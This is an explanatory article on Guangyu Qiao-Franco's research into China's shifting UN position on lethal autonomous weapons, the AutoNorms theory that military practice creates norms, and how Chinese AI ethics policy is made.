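# Guangyu Qiao-Franco on China, autonomous weapons and military AI

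## Who is Guangyu Qiao-Franco, and how does she study military AI?

Guangyu Qiao-Franco is an assistant professor of International Relations at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She studies how states try to make rules for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), with China as her main case. Much of her work concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

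China has repeatedly backed a legal ban on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still supported negotiating a binding treaty, though only "when the conditions are mature". Yet China is also developing weapons with growing autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with its support for a ban. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of China, Russia and the United States that Qiao-Franco co-wrote, cites Chinese defence policies that present an advantage in military AI as a way to win "intelligentised" warfare.

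In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) examine how China understands the division of decisions and tasks between people and weapons. They find that China supports a ban on a category of weapons it defines very narrowly, and that practices within the country compete with one another.

### From human trafficking to autonomous weapons

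Qiao-Franco has two degrees from Fudan University in Shanghai and a doctorate from the University of Melbourne, according to her Radboud University profile, *Dr G. Qiao-Franco (Guangyu)*. Before she turned to weapons research, she studied human trafficking in Southeast Asia, particularly how UN policy against it reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Qiao and Oishi (2019), in *Policy transfer from the UN to ASEAN*, describe how individual member states first took up the policy from the UN, and ASEAN then combined what they had taken up into a regional policy. Her book on the same subject, *UN-ASEAN Coordination* (2023), draws on 79 interviews with people who took part and follows the policy from the early 1980s through lobbying and regional debate.

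She began studying the regulation of AWS in 2019. In Radboud University's interview *When AI Pulls the Trigger*, she recalls that this kind of warfare was then still mainly in the future, but by the time of the interview she considered its use "more or less normal". In between, she worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark on AutoNorms, a project about how autonomous weapons change the norms of war. She moved to Radboud around the time her book came out, and the university now lists her as an honorary senior researcher of the project.

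In research on both trafficking and weapons, Qiao-Franco studies what happens to a rule or an idea as it passes from one institution to another. UN trafficking policy changed as governments, and then ASEAN, took it up. In the Chinese case, Qiao-Franco looks at how ideas move in the other direction, from groups inside the country to its diplomats. AutoNorms' report to its funder, listed on the European Commission's research database CORDIS as *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, describes China's UN position as an ambiguous reflection of the views of various groups in Chinese society.

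Qiao-Franco pursued the same interest in a 2026 report on China's export controls, which she led with Rogier Creemers of Leiden University for a network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. In their joint chapter, they trace how export controls began as a Cold War measure against communist states, became a tool against the spread of weapons, and then became an instrument of economic warfare. China, long a target of such controls, built its own in response to what it saw as the American use of economic dependence as a weapon.

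### The talks in Geneva

The UN debate on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States have discussed the subject there since 2014. Since 2017 they have met in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on what the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term that states define differently. Such groups have done the preparatory work for new treaties before, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up the rest.

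In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 Guiding Principles, one of which covers human–machine interaction. The principles are not binding, and supporters of a ban consider them a weak basis for law. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, later meetings turned to the elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding.

Nearly everyone in the diplomatic talks accepts that people should keep some control over the use of force, but they disagree about how much and at what stage. AutoNorms starts from the suspicion that armed forces have been deciding this themselves for decades.

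### How a practice becomes a norm

Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, led AutoNorms from August 2020 to July 2025 with a European Research Council grant of about €1.5 million. According to the project's CORDIS description, the team planned to look for norms in the military, international politics, technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the popular imagination. Qiao-Franco also contributed to the work on the popular imagination, with a study of military video games that she wrote with Paolo Franco.

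AutoNorms holds that practices can produce norms without a treaty or public debate. A practice is a patterned action in a social setting, such as designing, testing or operating a weapon, or negotiating about one. A norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. Bode and Huelss (2018) already used "norm" in this wide sense in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*.

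The process begins with design, when an AWS is given a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will apply force. Today's profiles are patterns of sensor data, such as a radar signature, a heat shape or a weight. Designers must decide how broad to make the pattern. A broader pattern makes the weapon miss fewer real targets, but it also covers more things that nobody meant to hit. A profile based on weight might fit a loaded lorry as well as an armoured vehicle. Engineering alone can't determine how many wrong hits are acceptable to avoid missing one more target, so whoever sets the acceptable error rate makes a value judgement, and may neither disclose it nor think much about it.

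Designers also make assumptions about the people who will operate the weapon. They decide how much the operator will see, how far to rely on the system's output and how long a person will have to object. An operator "in the loop" must approve an attack, while one "on the loop" watches and can step in. Either term can describe someone with real authority or almost none.

Then armed forces buy the weapon, train crews on it and use it, and other states do much the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, Bode and Huelss (2024) distinguish normality, what is usual or average, from normativity, what people take to be right. They argue that behaviour can also shape norms, whereas scholars tend to assume that norms come first and behaviour follows. In their account, people can grow used to a certain level of human control and in time use it to judge what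 is acceptable.

Public debate about weapons comes late, if it comes at all. Armies used anti-personnel landmines widely from the Second World War, but public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and the Ottawa Treaty banned them in 1997. Submarines, chemical weapons and cluster munitions show a similar lag.

### The air defence operator

The project's most developed example is air defence, where the weapons are old and widespread and some of their failures became public. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 systems. According to Bode's summary of the report, they concluded that decades of development, testing and use have gradually diminished human control.

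Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces this to the 1960s, when navies faced anti-ship missiles that flew low over the water and military planners doubted that human crews could react in time. Designers therefore automated one task after another. Ship-mounted systems such as the American Phalanx, the French Crotale and the Russian AK-630M can all track and target automatically. The Crotale's operator can override the system's choice, but only for a limited time. About 89 states now operate air defence systems of some kind.

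Automation left the operator with less to do but made the remaining work harder. The operator may have nothing useful to do for long stretches, then have to accept or reject a target as soon as the system presents it. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that the time available is sometimes as short as ten seconds. An operator who has been passively supervising may have only a poor picture of what is happening outside. The system's complexity also makes it difficult to tell why it has classed a particular aircraft as hostile, and ten seconds is hardly enough time to check. The operator in this example falls short on all three requirements for meaningful control identified in the human factors research that Bode and colleagues cite: a working understanding of the system, a grasp of the situation and the capacity to question the machine's output.

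Bode's evidence includes five failures. Three are the shooting down of airliners: Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 in 2020. The other two are friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She treats the operator's difficulties as one factor, not the whole cause. Researchers chose these cases because something went wrong, so they cannot show how well operators usually cope. They do show that having a human make the decision is no guarantee against a terrible mistake, although much official reassurance assumes it is.

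States kept these systems and built more. Bode infers from this a norm that treats a reduced human role as appropriate. The norm developed unintentionally from many separate decisions about design and use, each of which probably seemed sensible to the people who made it.

### The rival view: norms come from argument and law

Most research on international norms focuses on what happens in public. In the classic account, campaigners and governments argue publicly for a new standard, win over a critical mass of states and write the standard into law, which then guides behaviour. Later scholars paid more attention to how states dispute and reinterpret norms, sometimes through actions rather than words, but they still looked mainly at public actions. On this view, a norm on autonomous weapons has barely begun to form, because the GGE has produced no treaty. If AutoNorms is right, a norm already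 exists, and the negotiators of any treaty will have to confront it.

Qiao-Franco treats negotiating as one practice among several and compares China's statements in Geneva with what China builds and plans. A researcher who thinks that norms come from deliberation would instead ask whether those statements help or hinder a ban.

The UN is still relevant. Bode and Huelss describe several ways a public debate can relate to an existing practice. Diplomats may criticise the practice, which gives them the best chance of changing it, or endorse it and so entrench it. They may agree on a new rule that some states ignore, so that two sets of practices conflict, as has happened with the treaties on nuclear weapons. Or they may not mention the practice at all. According to CORDIS, states discussing AWS have either ignored older systems, set them aside by arguing that they have human operators, or held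 them up as "best practices".

States that develop these weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and requires them, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants. But the law is ambiguous enough to support quite different judgements about what is appropriate.

### Secrecy, and the trouble with habits

A theory about what happens out of public view is hard to find evidence for. Qiao-Franco could interview the people who had made the policy for her book, but no outside researcher will be allowed to watch a Chinese or Russian military exercise. The AutoNorms team instead attends UN meetings, talks to officials off the record, reads manufacturers' brochures and compares military systems with similar civilian ones, which have better technical documents. Bode told Ruigrok that she was surprised how much this reveals,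 and that accidents also help, because people talk and reports appear after a major failure.

Open sources can also contradict each other. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 to attack retreating fighters without direct human control. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised both "autonomous and manual modes". Bode and colleagues accept that the truth is difficult to verify. Bode argues more modestly that many such weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval. Brochures can support that claim, but they cannot show what a crew did on a particular day. Relying on accidents also limits the study of China, because none of the five air defence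 failures involved a Chinese weapon and any lessons about Chinese practice can be drawn only by analogy.

A harder, conceptual problem is that people do many things repeatedly without thinking them right. If an operator approves nearly every target the system presents, that may reflect a norm about human control or a bad habit that the operator's own commanders would condemn. Bode and Huelss concede that in real cases one usually cannot separate the normal from the normative, which they compare to two sides of a coin. They deliberately define norms broadly, because a narrow definition would exclude the everyday procedural standards that interest them. They leave it to further detailed studies to explain how usual practice comes to be seen as right.

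That is candid, but it leaves the theory open to an objection. If every settled routine counts as a norm, the claim that practices make norms is true by definition and not very interesting. Other scholars of practice have noticed this problem. *Normativity in practice*, an article about global protests, criticises research in this field for treating practices mainly as patterns, and proposes looking for the moral judgements that people pass on what others do in public. That test is sensible but hard to apply to a control room that no outsider can enter.

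It can be applied in Geneva, however. People can follow a habit without defending it, but when they defend a practice as good, they have made a judgement about it. Delegations that present existing weapons as models of "best practice" are saying what they consider appropriate, on the record and in front of other states. Their statements are better evidence of a norm than the existence of automated guns, however numerous, and they come from the public deliberation that AutoNorms set out to look beyond.

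## What does China propose at the UN, and which weapons would it cover?

China's papers and speeches in Geneva since 2016 show which weapons it is publicly willing to call unacceptable. Its diplomats have been inconsistent about whether a ban should cover building LAWS or only using them.

### 2016: the blinding laser model

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS". Its model was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which outlawed the weapons before armies had begun to fight with them. States that join the 1995 protocol may not use or transfer lasers designed to blind people, but they may still develop them, so a LAWS protocol that followed the same pattern would not stop research.

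The delegation gave mainly legal reasons. It accepted that IHL applied to LAWS, but doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians. It said the weapon could not make proportionate decisions by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable afterwards. Many states already review new weapons for legality. China thought these reviews useful but inadequate, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It also expected LAWS to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent.

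China had not yet defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It wanted states to agree on a definition before anything else and to define the human role strictly. It rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague.

### 2018: five features

In April 2018 China offered its own definition. In the text that Bode and colleagues quote, a LAWS has five features:

1. Lethality: it carries a large enough payload, and has the means, to kill.
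2. Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls it during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns on its own from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Other supporters of a ban prefer to identify AWS by their autonomy and lack of human control. China's definition also requires the weapon to be impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to develop beyond its design.

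Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the call for a protocol had disappeared from the paper. In its place she found only a request to consider how general legal norms apply and a warning against impeding the development of AI. But a few days later, on 13 April, the delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover use only.

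On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible, because a ban on use still allows a state to build, test and stockpile a weapon as long as it doesn't use it in war. China's definition would probably have exempted the drones anyway, since it doesn't count a swarm that someone can call off as a LAWS.

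Kania also compared the diplomats' definition with the 2011 edition of the Chinese military's own dictionary of terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that could distinguish its targets would not be a LAWS under the diplomats' definition, because a LAWS kills regardless of target. Kania assumes that military thinking has changed since 2011. Even so, the comparison suggests that the diplomats and the armed forces had different weapons in mind.

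### 2021 and 2022: acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In December 2021 China presented a paper on military AI in general. China's delegate said the country opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty, the South China Morning Post reported. The paper called for regulation to build trust between countries, prevent an arms race and ease humanitarian concerns. In the same year, according to Bode and colleagues, China said it supported a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that humans cannot suspend at any time. That went further than China's 2018 position, which covered only use.

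China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the five features of its 2018 definition almost word for word. In 2018 these features had defined LAWS as a whole, so a weapon lacking even one of them fell outside the definition. In 2022 China used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit, and added a second class of "acceptable" ones, which states should regulate. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must comply with IHL.

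This was a concession, because it brought ordinary autonomous weapons into the discussion. China also retreated from its earlier position. In 2016 it had presented autonomy itself as a legal problem and doubted that machines could distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh harm at all. By 2022 it accepted that highly autonomous weapons could meet those legal duties.

The proposed regulation was loose and would let each country choose its own measures "based on their own national situation", although China had complained in 2016 that national weapons reviews differed from state to state. China also asked for proper training, human–machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and "self-restraint" in research and development. For unacceptable weapons, it again suggested following the blinding laser protocol, but did not say whether the ban would cover development.

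In 2022 China made "human control" the test of an acceptable weapon but did not say how much control was enough. The Lieber Institute describes China's position as "meaningful human control", a phrase China had rejected in 2016. China's 2022 wording is broader, because it could describe either an operator who approves each target or one who supervises and can call off an attack.

### Must a weapon have all five features?

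China's 2022 wording suggests that a weapon would need all five characteristics to be banned. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "with all of the five characteristics", and the Lieber Institute reads the list as cumulative and finds it unchanged in China's contributions through 2025. But China complicated this by also writing that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" the five. If a weapon has to meet every item, adding characteristics would narrow the ban, whereas adding to a list of forbidden things usually widens it.

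The definition leaves out a lot, as a hypothetical case shows. A soldier launches a loitering munition over a stretch of road. The weapon circles, compares its sensor readings with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and dives when they match. Nobody approves the strike, but the soldier can follow the flight and recall the weapon at any point before the dive.

The munition carries an explosive charge, so it is lethal. It is arguable whether the munition is autonomous in China's sense. If all goes to plan, nobody intervenes between launch and impact, but the soldier supervises throughout, so China could reasonably answer that human control is not absent from the entire task. The munition lacks the other three features. The soldier can end the mission. The munition attacks only what fits its profile, and although it may hit a loaded lorry by mistake, that is different from attacking regardless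 of target. Its software does not change in flight, so it does not evolve. The munition therefore meets one of the five conditions, or two if it counts as autonomous, and China's ban would not cover it.

Suppose the enemy then jams the radio link, as often happens in war. The soldier can no longer recall the munition, and nobody controls it. It now has three of the features, but it is still not "unacceptable", because it chooses among targets and does not learn. It is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. A weapon can therefore end up in neither of China's two categories partway through a flight.

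Bode and colleagues use the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an AWS, a weapon that selects and strikes its target without anyone intervening. The munition meets this definition even when the link works and the soldier can recall it.

It is hard to think of a weapon that would meet the definition in China's proposed ban. One that killed regardless of target would already violate IHL, so the ban would add little to existing law. If the weapon were also impossible to stop and liable to develop abilities that nobody had foreseen, few commanders would want it, because it would endanger their own army.

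Outsiders often lack the facts to apply such a test to real weapons. China's CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43 loitering munitions can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets, according to Bode and colleagues. That doesn't settle the decisive question of whether they can also attack without someone's approval, and whether crews would let them. One model may have several modes, as the dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 showed, and the wreckage won't necessarily reveal which one was on. China's criteria are particularly hard to check from outside because they depend on whether anyone could have intervened and on how the software learns.

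### The case for a narrow definition

In 2022, China argued for keeping the discussion narrow, partly so that it could produce a result. Much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, and China warned that a broader discussion would raise more concerns and disagreements. The CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. An attack involves several steps, from observing to deciding and acting, and autonomy in some of them need not cause indiscriminate harm. For example, a reconnaissance drone may navigate by itself without endangering any civilian. China also argued that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

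The blinding laser protocol gives this some support. It bans only lasers designed specifically to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance, which can also injure eyes. States agreed to it because they had to give up very little. In a forum that works by consensus, a modest ban that passes may do more good than an ambitious one that a single state blocks, and it could establish that some uses of machines in war are off limits.

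A short list of features also looks clearer than a phrase such as "meaningful human control", which every government can interpret to suit the weapons it already has. Bode and colleagues grant that China's definition offers "conceptual clarity", but some of its features are clearer than others. It is fairly easy to say whether a weapon has an off switch, and much harder to say when a machine's learning has exceeded "human expectations", or whose expectations count. China itself asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution.

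It is also doubtful that agreement would be easier, since Russia has opposed any new binding rules. Even if countries agreed to ban such extreme weapons, Kania warned that the ban might be merely symbolic while implicitly legitimising everything outside it, including highly autonomous weapons with a shutdown switch. The regulation China proposed in 2022 for acceptable weapons would partly address this problem, but only if governments follow rules that they write for themselves.

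### Waiting for mature conditions

China's more recent statements have focused on timing. In 2024 it supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", according to the Lieber Institute. In October 2025 it told the UN that states, before negotiating, should agree on the scope of regulation and on what the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called "working characterisations", meaning a provisional description of LAWS. The next month China abstained when 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for completion of the preparatory work on an instrument. In a working paper for the CCW, China (2025) nevertheless described its own approach to military AI as "responsible and constructive".

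By March 2026 the GGE was working from a description quite unlike China's. According to a transcript of that month's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the main test in the chair's draft was whether a weapon can identify, select and engage targets. That is close to the Red Cross definition, and a weapon can do all three without being unstoppable or indiscriminate. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus, and the elements it agreed included a characterisation of LAWS.

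One of China's conditions for negotiating now seemed largely satisfied. China could still say the matter was open, because the group had agreed its text without prejudice to later talks and had not settled whether an instrument would be binding. At a preparatory meeting the following week, China said that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In a later session, also transcribed by the United Nations, Austria demanded a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Shortly afterwards, China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, a request that puts no pressure on other states because any state can block a decision. China mentioned neither a ban nor a binding treaty in these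 two short speeches.

China may have gone a little further at the November review conference. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The phrase is vague enough to describe much of what China had said since 2018. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

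### How Qiao-Franco and her co-authors read the record

In their 2023 comparison of the three powers, Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts call China's support for a ban "qualified". They consider its threshold for regulation extremely high and object that a focus on full autonomy ignores less autonomous weapons that still cause problems. China's own texts support this assessment, most clearly the 2022 working paper.

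Bode and colleagues, who had attended GGE meetings, also saw no clear sign that the Chinese delegation was pushing for a binding instrument. Nobody else can check this impression, but it fits well with China's abstention in 2025 and its speeches of September 2026. The researchers found no published Chinese law or other domestic measure against developing AWS. China had issued principles and standards for civilian AI meant to keep it under human control, but Bode and colleagues left open whether such restraint would spread to the armed forces.

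Meanwhile China was building uncrewed combat systems for land, sea and air that need little human intervention. Besides the loitering munitions, the paper's examples include the CH-4 and Divine Eagle drones and robots armed with machine guns, which manufacturers exhibit at shows in Beijing and Zhuhai. These examples show that China is interested in autonomy, but not that it has breached its declared position, because nothing in the paper's description suggests that any of these weapons has all five features.

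They argue that China is motivated more by worry about better-armed rivals, above all the United States, than by fear of machines escaping human control. Chinese analysts watched American forces defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and later use drones across the Middle East, and many concluded that the United States led in applying AI and robotics to war. In 2021 China warned that advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and a ban could help restrain such states.

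That reading fits China's language in 2021 better than its 2016 paper, which is mostly about civilians, proportionality and accountability. It also explains China's support for a ban better than it explains China's definition of LAWS. The proposed ban would exempt weapons that a soldier can switch off, including American ones, so a government that mainly wanted to restrain the United States would have had good reason to define LAWS more broadly.

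## Why does China's position pull in different directions?

China calls for a ban on LAWS but defines them so narrowly that hardly any weapon qualifies. In 2023 Qiao-Franco and Bode offered an explanation other than bad faith: China has no single idea of how to divide work between people and weapons. Chinese actors in four areas (the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy) follow competing practices, which lead to different views of how much autonomy a machine should have and how much control a person should keep. China's position on LAWS reflects all of these views, so Qiao-Franco and Bode find in it "many shades of grey".

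The argument applies the AutoNorms theory to a single country. The air defence study found many states drifting towards one norm, but Qiao-Franco and Bode see several norms forming side by side in China and pulling the official position in different directions. They also think the narrow definition serves to separate LAWS from what China considers "beneficial" uses of AI. China can then condemn LAWS without condemning the autonomy that its industry and armed forces want.

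### Four areas of practice

Qiao-Franco's other joint work and research from outside AutoNorms give some idea of the actors involved. Those in the economy include companies, local governments and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which all want to get AI into use fast. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes local governments that offer tax breaks, cheap land and subsidised loans. In 17 national pilot zones, companies and research institutes may bypass some regulations. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2018 that the government wanted to avoid "imposing a regulatory straitjacket right away". These examples suggest a preference for letting machines do what they can and adding a human check if something goes wrong, though none of them concerns weapons. A firm that makes navigation software for delivery drones would have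 good reason to fear a treaty that treated autonomy itself as the danger.

Scientists are in a more awkward position, because they develop the technology and also help to write its ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees AI research and generally favours loose rules. In 2019 it set up an expert committee to draw up an ethical framework, with members from institutions including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University. The committee's norms for "new-generation" AI cover human control over AI and human responsibility for it. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, notes that the norms specify no means of enforcement or punishment. Researchers can therefore endorse human control in principle without much effect on what they build.

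In defence, the armed forces, their universities and the arms companies develop weapons, buy them and write about how to use them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University in Washington, examines thousands of requests to suppliers that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. A common argument for autonomy is speed. According to a 2020 paper from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, people already have to rely on intelligent weapons in cyberspace and electronic warfare, and hypersonic weapons and swarms may create other battles too fast for human decisions.

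Yet the military also has reasons to keep its weapons under human control. Kania describes a command culture so centralised that the military hesitates to give people much discretion, let alone machines. She thinks it would accept human supervision of a weapon without direct control, as long as the weapon stays controllable. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes experts at China's National University of Defense Technology who expect large-scale use of military AI to make crises more uncertain and harder to control. Together, these views suggest that a weapon may do a great deal by itself as long as somebody can stop it, which closely fits China's definition of LAWS.

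China's diplomats try to win over other governments and keep the country from becoming isolated. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek interpret much of China's later activity at the UN as a response to the fear of containment. In July 2024 China led a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, less than four months after the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on AI. Chinese diplomats also want UN rules to leave each country free to regulate AI in its own way. The phrase "human control" is useful to them because many governments can agree on it, and supporting a ban on a few extreme weapons probably earns goodwill without requiring China to give up much.

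Most of this evidence concerns civilian AI, and it doesn't show how one ministry's view came to be included in a paper in Geneva. Military authors also disagree among themselves about autonomy, as civilian agencies do about regulation. The science and industry ministries generally want less regulation, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, wants more.

The diplomatic record does contain one possible sign of domestic interests, the 2018 paper's warning against impeding the development of AI. Input from people concerned with industry or research would explain the warning, though a diplomat could have written it unprompted.

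### How China's AI ethics changed

The exchange between officials, scholars and companies is easier to follow for civilian AI. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Qiao-Franco and Zhu (2022) study Chinese policymaking as the work of a community of practice, a fairly stable group of people who develop a shared approach by learning and solving problems together. Government officials cultivate and lead this community, which also includes members from academia and the private sector. Qiao-Franco and Zhu examine how the members organise themselves while dealing with a particular problem, and trace changes in China's ethical concerns to what the members learn.

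Between 2015 and 2018, official Chinese plans treated AI mainly as a source of growth and paid little attention to its risks. From 2019, policy became more cautious, and regulators introduced narrower rules as particular harms appeared. Qiao-Franco and Zhu call the approach "prudent but accommodative". The state gives a new industry room to develop and steps in when the industry threatens national security, social stability or the public good.

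China's regulation of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video made with AI, is one example. The standards committee that deals with them includes scholars and representatives of SenseTime, Tencent, Xiaomi and other technology companies. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration issued binding provisions on "deep synthesis", which require providers to label synthetic content and give regulators a basis for fines. Companies can tell officials what kind of labelling is feasible, but officials decide the rules' aims, which include controlling political content online. In a talk on the study *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics* (2023), Qiao-Franco cautioned that Chinese principles such as privacy and fairness resemble Western ones but have different meanings.

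The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, also found that scholars and research institutes help shape China's AI rules, so the evidence that many groups contribute does not depend on Qiao-Franco's theory. It is harder to show that these groups learn together. Officials lead the process, and a company may join a standards committee only to protect its products. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also observe that public backlash usually leads to tighter controls and foreign competition to looser ones. Such pressures might have produced the 2019 change without any shared learning. Better evidence of learning would be a member that changed its position during the work, such as a company that came to acknowledge a risk it had earlier dismissed.

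### Do civilian limits reach the armed forces?

Civilian rules have become firmer since Bode and colleagues left this question open in 2023. In 2026 China issued new rules on AI ethics reviews. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the system combines ethics committees inside organisations, external service centres and government-led expert reviews. It applies to universities, research institutions and companies. Some of these also do military research, so an ethics committee could in principle object to a weapons project, though the requirement to have a committee is not evidence that any has done so.

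The Chinese military has its own ethical debate about AI. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the views of Chinese official, military and academic sources. It finds active discussion, but the discussion favours an ethics based on national sovereignty over one based on universal principles, and it prioritises human control under Communist Party leadership.

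Party-led control differs from the control that treaty campaigners have in mind. A weapon could meet the Party's standard by obeying the chain of command, whatever it did to civilians. Kania gives a small example of the Party's worry about unpredictable machines, a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. The armed forces have even more reason to worry about such machines because their duties include keeping the Party in power.

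Chinese defence experts also have practical doubts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reports that they question whether military AI is trustworthy and whether the armed forces have adequate standards and testing. These doubts could restrain the use of autonomous weapons, but only until engineers resolve them.

Ethical principles have not stopped the Chinese state from using AI against its own citizens. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists there with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Since these principles have not restrained the security services, they are unlikely to restrain the army by themselves. So far, the limits that Chinese military writers favour seem to come mainly from their concerns about command and reliability.

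### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

In April 2018, Kania thought that China might be keeping its options open on purpose. The Chinese military has a doctrine of "legal warfare", which involves using international law to deny an opponent legitimacy and restrict what it can do. Vague support for a ban could pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue, while China kept developing its own weapons. Kania saw a precedent in the UN talks on cyber security. China had repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while its military built up offensive cyber forces.

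She presented this as a possibility, and some of her evidence counts against it. She cited research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that limited its own freedom. She also suspected that the diplomats' and the military's positions differed somewhat, which is close to what Qiao-Franco and Bode later argued.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson go further and call the strategic use of ambiguity a defining principle of the Chinese debate. They argue that it helps China balance international cooperation against national security. Their case is stronger than the one in Kania's short article because they draw on a much wider range of Chinese sources. Still, it is easier to show from published texts that ambiguity is common and useful than that anyone planned it.

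Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, puts more weight on China's view of the United States. Zeng reviewed 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Ninety mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. The Chinese writers treat it both as a rival to measure China against and as a model to copy.

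China showed little interest in military AI until 2015. Its interest grew after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, which relied on AI and robotics to preserve America's military lead, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a top Go player in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in intelligent warfare might never catch up, because war might not leave it enough time.

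Zeng's sample probably overstates the enthusiasm, since people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were unusual in warning that AI might bring the armed forces "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles are all public, and Zeng does not treat them as the military's official view. They also do more to explain why China wants such weapons than why it wants to ban some of them.

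The dates nevertheless suggest a connection. China called for a binding protocol in December 2016, when its strategists had just become alarmed about the American lead. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Nine months later China presented its five-part definition of LAWS. A country that feels behind has reason to restrain the leader, but once it expects to catch up, it has reason to protect its own programmes. China could have made this shift without any rivalry between its ministries.

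The same people can also want both weapons and rules. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a Chinese article on a Fudan University website, urges China to strengthen its ability to fight with AI and, in the next sentence, to promote global governance of the same technology. Someone who sees the United States as the main danger would see both as ways of dealing with it.

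### What evidence would settle it?

If competing practices shape China's position, drafts of its UN papers should show ministries arguing over the wording, and the wording should change as one ministry or another gains influence. If leaders chose the ambiguity, there should be instructions to keep certain terms vague, and the wording should stay much the same whichever ministry has the most influence. Outsiders are unlikely to see the drafts or instructions, but they can check whether the UN papers change when the ministries' influence does.

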